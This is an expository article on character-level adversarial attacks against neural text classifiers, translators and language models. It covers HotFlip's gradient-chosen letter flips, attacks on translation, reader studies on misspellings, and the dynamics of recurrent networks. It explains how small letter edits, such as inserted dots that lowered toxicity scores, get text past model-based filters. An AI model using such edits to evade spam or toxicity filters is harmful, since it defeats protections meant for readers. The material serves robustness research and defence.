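# Character-level adversarial attacks on neural text models

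## What a character-level model is and what an attack on it does

A character-level adversarial attack changes one or a few letters of a text so that a neural network gives a wrong output, while a person still reads the text correctly. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) attacked a network that classifies news items as World, Sports, Business or Science/Technology. For a sentence about the hundredth birthday of Soweto, the South African township, the network gave World, the correct class, a probability of 57%. Changing one letter, so that "mood" became "mooP", led the network to give Science/Technology 95%. In another item, about British party politics, changing "opposition" to "oBposition" moved the output from 75% World to 94% Business.

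These examples are more striking than the typical case. The network only narrowly classified the Soweto sentence correctly before the attack. On average, the attack changed 4.18% of an item's characters to make the network err with a confidence of 0.5, or about four characters in a sentence of that length.

People classified the edited text almost as accurately as the clean text. Ebrahimi and colleagues took 600 items that the network had classified correctly, edited half of them so that it failed, and had at least three crowd workers label each item. The workers' median accuracy was 87.49% on the clean items and 85.71% on the edited ones. Since the workers were asked to pick the topic, this is good evidence that the topic was still recognizable after the edits, but not that the workers failed to notice them.

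### How the model gets from letters to a prediction

A neural network computes with numbers, so text must first be converted into them. The alphabet is the fixed list of characters that the model accepts, such as letters, digits, punctuation marks and the space. Each character becomes a one-hot vector, with a 1 at that character's position in the alphabet and 0 everywhere else. A lecture from Wesleyan University encodes "hello" with an alphabet of only h, e, l and o, so "h" becomes (1, 0, 0, 0), "e" becomes (0, 1, 0, 0) and each "l" becomes (0, 0, 1, 0). All characters are equally far apart in this encoding, so "P" is no closer to "p" than to "7".

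Many models then replace the one-hot vector with an embedding, a shorter list of numbers that the model learns in training. *Indicatements that character language models learn English morpho-syntactic units and regularities* (2018) writes this step as $x = E^{T}v$, where $v$ is the one-hot vector and $E$ is a table with one row for each character. Since $v$ contains a single 1, the multiplication selects one row of $E$. Each row in HotFlip's network has 25 numbers.

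A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time and keeps a hidden state, a vector that represents everything it has read so far. *Alternative structures for character-level RNNs* (2015) describes a simple version in which the new state is $h_t = \sigma(A c_t + R h_{t-1})$, where $c_t$ is the one-hot vector of the current character, $h_{t-1}$ is the previous state, $A$ and $R$ are learned matrices, and $\sigma$ maps each entry of the result into the range from 0 to 1. The network uses the same $A$ and $R$ at every step. Each character therefore enters the calculation directly only once, and it affects later steps only through the hidden state.

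Simple recurrent networks are hard to train on long sequences because the training signal tends to shrink towards zero or grow very large as it passes back through many steps. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, eases this problem by adding a second vector, the cell state, which stores information for longer than the hidden state. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto (2026) divide each step into four parts: selecting what to remove from the cell state, selecting what to add, updating the cell state, and producing an output.

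The network turns its final numbers into output probabilities with the softmax function, which raises $e$ to the power of each number and divides each result by their sum. The outputs are positive and add up to 1. A news classifier outputs one probability for each class, and a model that predicts text outputs one for each character of the alphabet.

The loss is a number that increases as the model gives less probability to the correct output. It is usually the negative logarithm of that probability. The model gives World a probability of 57% on the Soweto sentence, so the loss is about 0.56. After the change to "mooP", the model gives Science/Technology 95%, which leaves at most 5% for World, so the loss is at least 3.0.

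The gradient of the loss measures how fast the loss would rise if each number it depends on increased slightly. Training computes the gradient for the model's parameters, the learned numbers in its tables, and adjusts them to lower the loss. An attacker leaves the parameters unchanged and computes the gradient for the input instead. HotFlip uses this gradient to estimate which substitution would raise the loss most.

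The model that HotFlip attacks also runs a convolutional network over the letters of each word and passes the resulting word vectors to the recurrent network, a design that comes from *Character-Aware Neural Language Models* (2015). The convolutional network slides 1,000 small filters, each six characters wide, along its input. The term "character-level model" covers both networks that take in one character per step and networks that build each word's vector from its characters. A word-level model has a fixed vocabulary and gives every unknown string the same placeholder. The character-aware design instead computes a separate vector for any string, including "mooP", but this vector may be closest to the vectors of the wrong words. When Ebrahimi and colleagues changed "local" to "loral", the nearest words included "moral" and "coral", and "local" was not among the first five.

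### Three kinds of task

Which outputs are wrong depends on the task. A language model predicts the next character. In an example from the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), the word is "machine", so the correct output after "m", "a" and "c" is "h", and the loss at that step depends on the probability the model gives to "h". An attack on such a model edits an earlier letter to shift probability from the correct character to another. A classifier assigns a label to the whole text, and an attack on it has to change that label.

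Translators and spelling correctors write out a new text, which can go wrong in many ways, some much worse than others. Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018), in *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, wanted a German-to-English system to write "psychopath" where it had written "therapist", and got this by respelling "Psychotherapeut" as "Psy6hothearpeiut". (The system was no great translator of this sentence to begin with. It had already turned the man's other profession, violin maker, into "wizard maker".)

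### Terms for attacks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model fail. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives a definition for text that a program can check. Given a model $f$, a text $S$ and a whole number $k$, a text $S'$ is an adversarial example if its edit distance from $S$ is at most $k$ and $f(S')$ differs from $f(S)$. If no such text exists, the model is $k$-robust at $S$.

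Edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of substitutions, insertions and deletions that turn one string into another. The distance from "Hello" to "Hallo", "Helo" or "Helloo" is 1, and the distance to "Haloo" is 2. Exchanging two neighbouring letters also counts as 2, so the misspelt "psychotherapist", with one substitution, one insertion and one exchange, is at distance 4 from the correct word. An attacker has many strings to search even at short distances. Abad Rocamora and colleagues prove that a sentence of 98 characters over an alphabet of 70 has at most 13,987 versions within distance 1, and the number of versions grows exponentially with the distance $k$.

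The definition does not mention the human reader, and a short distance does not guarantee that the meaning survives. German "Nacht" (night) and "nackt" (naked) are one letter apart, and a translator that writes "nude" for the second has made no mistake. An attacker needs a readable edit, one after which people still understand the text as they did before. Both HotFlip and the translation study approximate this with a rule that an edit may not produce a word already in the vocabulary. The rule is easy to apply, but it misses some changes of meaning. HotFlip's published edits include "ships" to "hips", which the rule presumably allowed because "hips" did not occur in the news text used for training.

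Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attack uses the model's parameters and gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs, as someone typing text into a website would. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines white-box more strictly, as full knowledge of the system including its training data, and uses "gray-box" for the cases in between. NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical. White-box attacks require an unusually well-informed attacker, and researchers study them mainly to learn how a system performs in the worst case.

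The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs whose output the attack makes wrong. A percentage alone is hard to interpret because studies divide by different totals and define a wrong output differently. In its first experiment, HotFlip attacked a tenth of a test set of 7,600 news items and counted a success only if the model gave the wrong class at least a set probability. When that threshold was 0.9 and the attack could change up to 10% of the characters, it succeeded on more than 90% of the items. In the translation study, Ebrahimi and colleagues divided by all the sentences in the test set. For attacks meant to remove one word, they also required the rest of the translation to stay close to the original translation, as measured by BLEU, a score for the overlap between two texts. This requirement excludes attacks that remove the word by turning the whole translation into gibberish.

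### The arrest of October 2017

A single letter may also have consequences without an attacker. In October 2017 a Palestinian construction worker posted on Facebook a picture of himself beside a bulldozer, with a morning greeting in Arabic. Facebook's software translated the greeting as "hurt them", and Israeli police arrested him. A police spokeswoman confirmed that he was arrested "on suspicion of incitement" and released shortly afterwards (Magid, 2017, *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for ‘good morning’ Facebook post*). Most other details come from the newspaper Haaretz, which reported that no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post. The police would neither confirm nor deny that account (AFP, 2017, *Mistranslated ‘good morning’ FB post leads to arrest of Palestinian*).

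This was an error, not an attack, because nobody had tampered with the greeting to mislead the software. In a statement printed in Gizmodo's *Palestinian Man Arrested After Facebook Auto-Translates ‘Good Morning’ as ‘Attack Them’*, a Facebook engineering manager apologised for a mistake by the company's translation systems but gave no cause.

Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute the error to a confusion between two Arabic words that differ by one character, and Magid also writes of "only one letter's difference". This is the most likely explanation, but it is not settled. Commenters on the linguistics blog post *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (Language Log, 2017) disagreed about which word the software had confused with the greeting. Some proposed a verb for "slaughter", one substitution away, and one preferred a verb for "hurt", one deletion away. Another found a rare dictionary sense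 of the greeting's own verb, "to attack by morning", which would explain the error without any difference in letters.

If the one-letter account is right, the software treated a correctly spelled word as another word at edit distance 1, and an attacker could exploit the same weakness deliberately. Ebrahimi and colleagues also saw the case as a reason to look beyond average translation quality. Translating "good morning" as "attack them" is far worse than translating it as nonsense, so they built attacks that target a particular word.

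### From spam filters to letters

The research began with spam. Dalvi and colleagues in 2004, and Lowd and Meek in 2005, showed that senders could alter messages to get past linear filters, which add up a weight for each feature of a message. In 2013, by NIST's account, groups around Szegedy and Biggio independently used gradients to find adversarial inputs. Szegedy's paper, presented at a conference in 2014, showed the effect in deep image classifiers and gave adversarial examples their name. *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) applied the method to text. It replaced whole words, on average about 9 of the 71 in a film review, until an LSTM misclassified each of 2,000 reviews from its training data. Character-level attacks followed in 2017, when Hosseini and colleagues lowered the toxicity scores of Google's Perspective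 service, which rates abusive comments, by putting dots or spaces between characters. Belinkov and Bisk showed in work published in 2018 that keyboard typos disrupt character-level translators. HotFlip, which appeared in December 2017, used gradients to choose letter edits, and the translation study followed in 2018. Most large language models now read tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but Abad Rocamora and colleagues found in 2024 that letter edits mislead these models too, including Meta's Llama 2.

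## How changing a letter differs from changing pixels

Text attacks take their basic idea from attacks on image classifiers. The simplest of these is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. The attacker starts with an image $x$ that the network correctly classifies as $y$, and computes

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y))$$

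Here $J$ is the loss, and $\nabla_x J$ is its gradient with respect to the image. The gradient has one entry for each number in the image (a colour pixel has three, for red, green and blue). The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry, as +1 or −1. Every number in the image moves by the same small amount $\epsilon$, upwards where an increase would raise the loss and downwards where a decrease would. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label uses the loss for that label and subtracts the step instead of adding it. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes both versions.

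In their best-known example, Goodfellow and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.007 and made GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, mistake a panda for a gibbon. A change of 0.007 corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, and the two pictures look the same to a person.

### Why a tiny step is enough for an image

Goodfellow and colleagues explain the attack with a linear model, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker moves each of $n$ inputs by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight, and the weights have an average size of $m$, the output changes by $\epsilon m n$. The change in the output therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though each input still changes by only $\epsilon$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If $m$ is 0.01 and $\epsilon$ is 0.007, the output changes by about 10.5, which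 can easily decide a classification.

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for the same attack to work. They note that designers choose components that behave almost linearly, such as the LSTM, because they are easier to train. As evidence, they report that an attack with an $\epsilon$ of 0.25 made one deep network misclassify 89.4% of the attacked test images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

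The result of the step is also still an image. Some numbers may leave the permitted range, which is 0 to 255 in an 8-bit file, and the attacker sets these to the nearest limit, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes. A stored image is also discrete, since each number has only 256 possible values. But these values are ordered and evenly spaced, and neighbouring ones look almost the same, so rounding to the nearest value barely changes the picture.

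### Why the same step fails on a letter

In the alphabet of h, e, l and o, the letter "h" is (1, 0, 0, 0). Suppose the gradient at this position is (−0.2, 0.5, 0.1, −0.3). A sign step with an $\epsilon$ of 0.007 gives (0.993, 0.007, 0.007, −0.007). No character has this vector, and rounding it to the nearest one that represents a character gives "h" again, which undoes the attack.

A larger $\epsilon$ does not solve the problem. At 0.5 the vector becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5), which is equally close to "h", "e" and "l". The gradient entry for "e" was five times the entry for "l", but the sign function discarded that difference, which an attacker needs to choose a letter. HotFlip therefore uses the sizes of the entries to rank complete substitutions.

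Changing a character's embedding instead of its one-hot vector has the same problem, because a point between two rows of the embedding table doesn't correspond to any character. Miyato and colleagues added noise to word embeddings in 2017 as a training method, and Ebrahimi and colleagues adapted it to characters for comparison with HotFlip. They call the resulting inputs "pseudo-adversarial examples" because nobody could type them.

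Every character substitution also has the same size. Replacing character $a$ with character $b$ subtracts 1 from the entry for $a$ in the one-hot vector and adds 1 to the entry for $b$, so the L2 (straight-line) length of the change is $\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2} = \sqrt{2}$. Substitutions at $N$ different positions in the text have a combined length of $\sqrt{2N}$.

L2 length alone does not explain why people see the letter edit but miss the image edit. Changing each of 150,528 numbers by 0.007 gives an L2 length of about 2.7, nearly twice that of a substitution, but the change is invisible because it is spread so thinly. A substitution changes only two entries and moves each across its full range, from absent to present or the reverse, like a pixel turning from black to white.

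The linear explanation therefore cannot account for a one-letter attack. A substitution alters two entries whether the text has 60 characters or 6,000, so there are no small effects to add up. If one letter overturns a confident prediction, the network must respond very strongly to that letter in that place. Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest that the network they attacked does so because its word vectors are so close together that a misspelt word easily ends up near the wrong words.

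The fixed size of a letter change also makes the gradient less reliable, because a gradient predicts the effect of a change well only if the change is small. *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Michel, Li and colleagues, 2019) uses gradients to replace whole words. One version of its attack considers only the ten words with the nearest embeddings, partly to keep the estimate accurate. An attacker can't limit letter changes to near neighbours in the same way when letters are one-hot encoded, because every other letter is equally far away.

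### How many edits there are to search

An attacker who cannot take a small step could try every edit instead. Suppose a text has 60 characters, each a letter or a space. Each character can be replaced with any of 26 others, which gives 60 × 26 = 1,560 texts with one substitution. For two substitutions, there are 1,770 pairs of positions and 26 × 26 = 676 ways to change each pair, which gives 1,196,520 texts. The number of texts with exactly $r$ substitutions is $\binom{60}{r} \times 26^r$. The last column of the table assumes, for illustration, that the attacker can test 1,000 texts a second.

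| Substitutions | Number of texts | Time to test them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,560 | 1.6 seconds |
| 2 | 1,196,520 | 20 minutes |
| 3 | 601,450,720 | 7 days |
| 4 | about 2.2 × 10¹¹ | 7 years |
| 5 | about 6.5 × 10¹³ | 2,000 years |

Allowing insertions and deletions as well roughly doubles the figures in the first row. Abad Rocamora and colleagues prove a bound on the number of texts within edit distance 1, which is 3,388 for this example. A single edit is still fairly easy to find in a longer text. The news items in their experiments have up to 844 characters. With the same 27 symbols, an item of that length has 21,944 possible single substitutions, which would take 22 seconds to test. An attacker can therefore test every single edit, and perhaps every combination of two edits in a short text, but not every combination of five.

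In a linear model, the effects of several edits add up, so an attacker could find the five most damaging substitutions by choosing the best letter at each position and keeping the top five, without testing every combination. In a recurrent network, the effect of one edit depends on the others, so the best pair may not include the best single edit. Abad Rocamora and colleagues cite a 2019 proof that finding the best attack on text is NP-hard even for convex classifiers, a comparatively simple class of models. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Practical attacks therefore use gradients or a limited number of queries to find good edits rather than the best ones.

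### What a misspelling costs a reader

An image attacker can choose $\epsilon$ so small that nobody sees the change. Michel and colleagues point out that a reader can generally see even a single changed character, and that text has no standard measure of distance like those for images. According to Abad Rocamora and colleagues, an imperceptible attack should leave a person's own answer unchanged and give the person no reason to suspect an attack. A letter edit can meet the first condition but often fails the second. Research on text attacks has therefore mostly required that the edited text stay readable, rather than that the edits go unnoticed.

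HotFlip's evidence that attacked text stays readable is an experiment in which crowd workers classified attacked news items almost as accurately as clean ones. But the task was easy, because the workers chose among four broad topics and a news item usually contains several words that reveal its topic. A worker could fail to decipher the attacked word and still answer correctly. The clean and attacked sets also contained different news items, so part of the small gap in accuracy may come from the choice of items. Ebrahimi and colleagues did not report how long the workers took or whether they noticed the edits.

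To support the claim that readers can infer the meaning after a few letter changes, Ebrahimi and colleagues cite a doctoral thesis in psychology, Rawlinson's *The Significance of Letter Position in Word Recognition* (1976). Rawlinson kept the first and last letters of words in place, usually one or two at each end, and either shuffled the letters between them or replaced them with x's. He concluded that readers identify the middle letters of a word largely independently of their position. The thesis supports the general idea that reading tolerates disorder, but most of the letters in a shuffled word are still correct. About 80% of HotFlip's edits are substitutions, which replace a correct letter with a wrong one.

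In 2003 a text circulated on the internet in which the inner letters of most words were jumbled, with the claim that Cambridge University had found such text easy to read. No such study existed. Rayner, White and colleagues (2006) tested the claim in *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*. Thirty students read 80 sentences in which about 40% of the words had two neighbouring letters swapped, while a device recorded their eye movements. They read normal sentences at 255 words per minute. Their speed fell to 227 words per minute when the swapped letters were inside the word, 189 when they were at the end and 163 when they were at the beginning. The students answered questions about the sentences accurately, though half of them said they had not understood a few words.

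Rayner and colleagues compare these results with a 1975 experiment in which Rayner and Kaiser replaced letters with wrong ones. The table shows both sets of results converted to reading time, where 1 is the time for normal text.

| Place of the change | Neighbouring letters exchanged | Similar-looking letters substituted | Dissimilar letters substituted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the word | 1.12 (probelm) | 2 (pncblem) | 3 (prkylem) |
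| End | 1.35 (problme) | 2 (problnc) | 3 (problky) |
| Beginning | 1.56 (rpoblem) | 2.5 (qroblem) | 4 (fyoblem) |

The columns come from different experiments, so the exact ratios between them mean little, but the gap between exchange and substitution is large. Every kind of substitution also reduced comprehension, except replacing letters inside the word with similar-looking ones. This evidence suggests that HotFlip mainly uses the type of edit readers find hardest. Some of its published examples also change the first letter, where edits disrupt reading most, as in "llps" for "Alps".

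HotFlip's texts probably stay readable because the edits are sparse. On average the attack changed about one character in 25, so at least three words in four remained intact, and readers could use them to work out the rest. By contrast, most of the substitutions in the table replace two letters of a seven-letter word.

Two later experiments confirm that letter exchanges slow readers more than they reduce understanding. In *Effects of Adult Aging on Letter Position Coding in Reading* (Warrington, McGowan and colleagues, 2019), 20 younger and 20 older adults read sentences in which every word of five or more letters could contain an exchange. Comprehension averaged 94% and did not differ between normal and altered sentences. Participants then went through the sentences again and circled any word they did not understand. Of the 40, 31 circled none of the altered words and nobody circled more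 than two, although they circled nine in ten of the random letter strings mixed in. The exchanges still slowed reading, and those at the beginning of a word again slowed it most.

In *Character-based Surprisal as a Model of Reading Difficulty*, Hahn, Bisk and colleagues (2019) had 16 participants read whole newspaper texts in which either 10% or 50% of the words contained an error. Each error was either a swap of neighbouring letters or a misspelling that real writers had made. The participants answered 72% of the questions correctly, against 70% in an earlier experiment with the same texts and no errors. They spent an average of 342 milliseconds on a word with an error and 307 on a word without one. They also read the correct words more slowly when half the words contained errors.

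Hahn and colleagues explain this pattern with a character-level LSTM. The network assigns a lower probability to "innocetn" than to the common misspelling "inocent", because "tn" is a rare sequence in English, and it predicts upcoming words less well when the preceding text is full of errors. Unusual letter sequences thus disrupt both readers and the network, but readers usually recover the intended word.

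None of these experiments measured how often people overlook an edit. Hahn and colleagues assume that errors often go unnoticed because proofreading is hard. The MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge writes, on a page about the internet text, that people are quite often unaware of reordered letters. But the participants in both 2019 experiments knew that they would see errors. Whether people notice an edit must also depend on the edit itself, since the capital letter in "mooP" stands out far more than a missing double letter.

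The Cambridge researchers also show that keeping each word's first and last letters in place does not guarantee readability. For example, they scramble the name of their own institute into "Citonogin and Brian Scenecis Uint".

### Judging whether the meaning survives

Michel and colleagues propose a test that applies to translation models as well as classifiers. An adversarial edit should preserve the meaning of the input and destroy the meaning of the output. If the edit didn't have to preserve the input's meaning, an attacker could replace a word with its opposite and count the changed translation as a success, even though the model had translated the new sentence correctly.

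To turn the test into a number, they compare texts with a similarity score $s$ between 0 and 1. Let $x$ be the original sentence and $\hat{x}$ the edited one, $y$ a human translation of the original, and $y_M$ and $\hat{y}_M$ the model's translations of the original and the edited sentence. The relative damage to the output is

$$d = \frac{s(y, y_M) - s(y, \hat{y}_M)}{s(y, y_M)}$$

or 0 if the score does not fall. The attack's success is $s(x, \hat{x}) + d$. A value above 1 means that the output has lost more than the input.

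Human ratings are the best measure of how similar two sentences are in meaning. Michel and colleagues use a scale from 0, for a completely different or meaningless sentence, to 5, for two well-formed sentences with the same meaning. A score of 4 means that the meaning is essentially the same but some expressions are unnatural, which fits many sentences with a typo. Two people rated each of 900 pairs of original and edited French sentences, and an expert settled disagreements.

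Ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so Michel and colleagues looked for an automatic score that correlates with them. The best was chrF, which measures how many short character sequences two texts share. Its correlation with the French ratings was moderate, at 0.586 where 1 would be perfect agreement, compared with 0.415 for the more common BLEU. A single score can still mislead. In one example, the French for "It was in July 1969", with two words misspelt, was translated as "This is. in 1969." The month is missing, but the measured damage is 0, presumably because the human translation begins with "This is" and the model's original translation did not.

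This measure was used to compare three attacks, each of which changed three words. The first could use any replacement word, the second only words with similar embeddings, and the third only misspellings, mostly made by swapping neighbouring letters inside the word. For a word-level LSTM translating from French, German and Czech, the similarity between the original and the edited input was 70 to 74 out of 100 for the first attack, about 78 for the second and 83 to 87 for the third. For comparison, 90% of the French pairs that people had rated 4 or 5 scored above 78. Misspelling was the only attack whose average success was consistently above 1.

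This supports the view that letter edits preserve meaning better than word replacements, with two reservations. First, a score based on shared characters favours edits that leave most characters unchanged. When Michel and colleagues checked the results with METEOR, which recognizes synonyms, it ranked the similar words above the misspellings for German and Czech. Second, they attacked models that take words or pieces of words as input, and a word-level model receives only a placeholder in place of a misspelt word. The damage to its output is therefore weak evidence about character-level models, though the ratings of the input apply to any model.

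Abad Rocamora and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Hou and colleagues, who reported that 56.5% of their own token-level attacks, which replace words, changed the meaning of the sentence.

### The rule against forming known words

Most attacks on character-level models do not use human judges. HotFlip and the translation study instead exclude any edit that produces a word already in the vocabulary.

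The rule excludes edits such as "Nacht" to "nackt", which change the correct translation. Ebrahimi and colleagues write that it avoids changes that a translator "would respond to as expected". Without the rule, correct translations of the altered text could count as successful attacks and inflate the success rate.

Michel and colleagues also require the altered word to be unknown. Their program swaps two neighbouring letters in the middle of a word, and tries again if the result is a known word. If no swap works, or the word has three letters or fewer, it repeats the last letter until the string is unknown. They use unknown strings to preserve the meaning for the reader, and also because such strings do the most damage to a word-level model, which has no entry for them.

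The rule lets through some real words, such as HotFlip's "hips", and also rejects some harmless edits. Most people reading "a letter form my sister" understand "from" without effort, but the rule forbids that edit because "form" is a word.

An unknown string doesn't have to be readable either. "Fyoblem" would pass the rule, although substitutions of its kind quadrupled the reading time, and so would "eoynam", one of the random strings that Warrington and colleagues used to check that their participants were paying attention. The limit on the number of edits therefore has to exclude such strings, but it is sometimes loose. HotFlip could change up to 10% of the characters, and the attacks on single words in the translation study could change up to 20%, although they usually needed far fewer. Michel and colleagues criticize earlier attacks on translators, including those in that study, for largely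 ignoring whether the input keeps its meaning. Research on spelling correctors often places much tighter restrictions on the attacker, which Abad Rocamora and colleagues call unrealistic.

The reading experiments lend the rule some support because Warrington and colleagues also followed it, and none of their letter swaps produced a real word. Their finding that people understand altered words therefore applies to strings like "porblem" but would not carry over to pairs such as "calm" and "clam", where only context can show the reader which word was meant.

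### Whether a visible typo is a true counterpart

A typo is arguably too different from an invisible pixel change to deserve the same name. Goodfellow and colleagues provide the best support for this objection, though they do not discuss text. They argue that a classifier has no good reason to treat two images differently if the difference is smaller than the precision of the camera or the file. An attack that small shows that the classifier responds to something that carries no information. But a letter always carries some information, so it is not obviously unreasonable for a network that has learned how much one letter can matter, as in "Nacht" and "nackt", to respond to "mooP". A human moderator may also notice a visible edit.

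Michel and colleagues take the opposing view that what matters is whether an edit preserves meaning. If two sentences mean the same thing, a good model should give equivalent outputs for both, so a large difference exposes a fault even if people can see the edit. Many text models also run without a human moderator. A spam or toxicity filter, for example, classifies a message before a person reads it, and the sender only needs the eventual reader to understand it.

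Researchers also accept visible changes to images. Goodfellow and colleagues used an $\epsilon$ of 0.25 on handwritten digits, which is a quarter of the range from black to white and easy to see. They defended it by arguing that people can still read the altered digits without difficulty, which is the same standard that text attacks use. Some text edits, however, are practically invisible. The Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а" look the same in most fonts, so an attacker can swap them if the model accepts both alphabets.

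Preserved meaning is a better standard than invisibility for judging whether a model has made an error, because the correct output depends on what the text means, not how neatly it is typed. Invisibility affects how likely an attack is to succeed when a person checks the text first. For letter edits, this likelihood is largely unknown because researchers asked people what a text meant but seldom whether anything in it looked wrong.

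## How one letter changes a recurrent model's next prediction

After a recurrent network reads "Washingtpn D.", the wrong "p" is four characters back and can affect the next prediction only through the hidden state.

In the simple network $h_t = \sigma(A c_t + R h_{t-1})$, substituting "p" for "o" swaps one column of $A$ for another (or one embedding for another, if the network has an embedding table), and the state moves by some amount $\delta_t$. At the next step the clean and the edited text supply the same letter, so the two calculations differ only in the old state. If the shift is small, its size after the step is approximately

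$$\delta_{t+1} \approx J_{t+1}\,\delta_t$$

where $J_{t+1}$ is the Jacobian, a table of how fast each entry of the new state changes with each entry of the old one. It equals $R$ with every row multiplied by the slope of $\sigma$ at that entry. After $k$ more letters the shift is about $J_{t+k} \cdots J_{t+1}\,\delta_t$. The edit fades if these Jacobians mostly shrink the shift and grows if they stretch it. Much the same product makes training signals vanish or explode over long sequences. The final layer then turns the shifted state into different scores, and the softmax function turns those into different probabilities.

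In an LSTM, part of the shift passes through the cell state, which the network multiplies at each step by numbers between 0 and 1. This multiplication can preserve the shift for many letters but cannot enlarge it. The shift can still grow indirectly, because the multipliers depend on the hidden state.

### A network with a single number as its state

The smallest possible example has one number as its hidden state:

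$$h_t = \tanh(w\,h_{t-1} + u), \qquad h_0 = 0$$

The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. The input $u$ is 0.3 for the letter "a", −0.3 for "b" and 0 for "c". The next character is either "x" or "y", and the probability of "x" is sigmoid$(4h + 1)$, where sigmoid$(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$. The table covers "acc" and "bcc", which differ only in their first letter, for two values of $w$.

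| $w$ | Text | State after letter 1 | After letter 2 | After letter 3 | Probability of "x" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | acc | 0.291 | 0.525 | 0.781 | 0.984 |
| 2 | bcc | −0.291 | −0.525 | −0.781 | 0.107 |
| 0.5 | acc | 0.291 | 0.145 | 0.072 | 0.784 |
| 0.5 | bcc | −0.291 | −0.145 | −0.072 | 0.671 |

With $w = 2$, the gap between the two states grows from 0.58 to 1.56, and the prediction changes from "x" to "y". With $w = 0.5$, the gap shrinks to 0.14, and "x" remains the more likely character.

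The Jacobian of this network is the single number $w(1 - h_t^2)$. For $w = 0.5$, it never exceeds 0.5, so every shift in the state at least halves with each letter. For $w = 2$, it is close to 2 when the state is near 0, so a small shift roughly doubles, but it drops below 1 once the state is more than 0.71 from 0, and the shift then shrinks.

The effect of an edit therefore depends on its position. With $w = 2$, changing the first letter of "ccc" to "b" lowers the probability of "x" from 0.731 to 0.107. But after an "a" and a long run of "c"s, the state settles at about 0.958, and changing the last "c" to "b" lowers the probability only from 0.992 to 0.991. The first letter continues to affect the state however many "c"s follow it.

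The example also shows how far off the Jacobian approximation can be. For $w = 2$, the Jacobians along "acc" multiply to 1.13, which predicts a final gap of 0.66 instead of the true 1.56. For $w = 0.5$, the prediction is almost exact. Attacks that use gradients to rank edits have the same problem.

A real network has hundreds of numbers in its state, and some combinations of them may behave like $w = 2$ while others behave like $w = 0.5$. The damage then depends on which combinations the new letter shifts.

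### How quickly a network recovers

Ordinary text also contains letters to which a network assigns low probability. In *Multiplicative LSTM for sequence modelling*, Krause, Murray and colleagues (2016) measured how well two character-level networks predicted the text that followed such letters. They trained the networks on a large collection of mostly English text with mark-up, picked out the 10% of test characters that were hardest for the networks to predict, and recorded the loss on the next four characters. Loss is measured in bits, and each extra bit means that the network gave the correct character half the probability.

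| Network | All characters | Surprising character | 1 later | 2 later | 3 later | 4 later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer LSTM | 1.53 | 6.29 | 2.48 | 2.25 | 1.79 | 1.67 |
| Multiplicative LSTM | 1.42 | 6.27 | 2.26 | 2.04 | 1.61 | 1.51 |

The ordinary LSTM's loss of 2.48 bits corresponds to a probability of about 18% for the correct character, compared with 35% at its average loss. By the fourth character, the loss is almost back to normal.

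Part of this rise probably occurs because a surprising letter often starts an unfamiliar name, whose next letters are hard to predict even without a disturbed state. The difference between the networks is better evidence of a disturbed state. The multiplicative LSTM, which in effect uses a different matrix $R$ for each input letter, is 0.11 bits better overall but 0.22 bits better immediately after a surprising letter.

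Krause and colleagues explain this as a conflict between memory and flexibility. To remember anything for long, an ordinary recurrent network must give its old state much more weight than the new letter. Its next state is then very similar whatever letter comes next, and it may need many letters to leave a bad state. Maupomé and Meurs (2019) give the same reason why simple recurrent networks have trouble recovering from mistakes in *Multiplicative Models for Recurrent Language Modeling*.

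Neither study edited any text. An attacker would look for the letter whose effect lasts longest, so a model would probably need more than the estimated four or so characters to recover from the edit.

### When a changed prediction is an error

After "the ca", "t" or "r" is a good guess for the next character. Neither is a good guess after "the co", so a network that changes its prediction when "a" becomes "o" has made no mistake. But after "Washingtpn D.", a reader still expects "C" despite the typo.

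For classifiers, the usual rule is that the edited text must keep its correct label. But *Finite-context Indexing of Restricted Output Space for NLP Models Facing Noisy Input* (2023) warns that substituting one letter may change the right answer in natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Attacks on text prediction are harder to judge because several continuations can be correct at once. *Ethical Challenges in Data-Driven Dialogue Systems* (2017) described how to define an adversarial example for models that generate text as an open problem. In *RNN-Test* (2019), Guo, Zhao and colleagues still found no standard and used general performance scores instead.

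A changed next-character prediction can reasonably be counted as an error if people who read the edited text still expect the original continuation and the model now gives that continuation much less probability. Readers are most likely to expect the original continuation when the edit is in a finished word and the context leaves little choice about what follows, as in "Washingtpn D.". If the edited word is unfinished, readers may not know which word the writer meant.

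Three measures describe the size of the change:

- The top character either changes or stays the same. This matters most to someone who sees only one suggestion, but it counts a move from 51% to 49% as a complete failure and ignores a drop from 99% to 51%.
- The loss on the true continuation rises if the model gives less probability to the character that really follows in the clean text. This is the measure closest to the criterion, provided that the edit has not changed what should follow.
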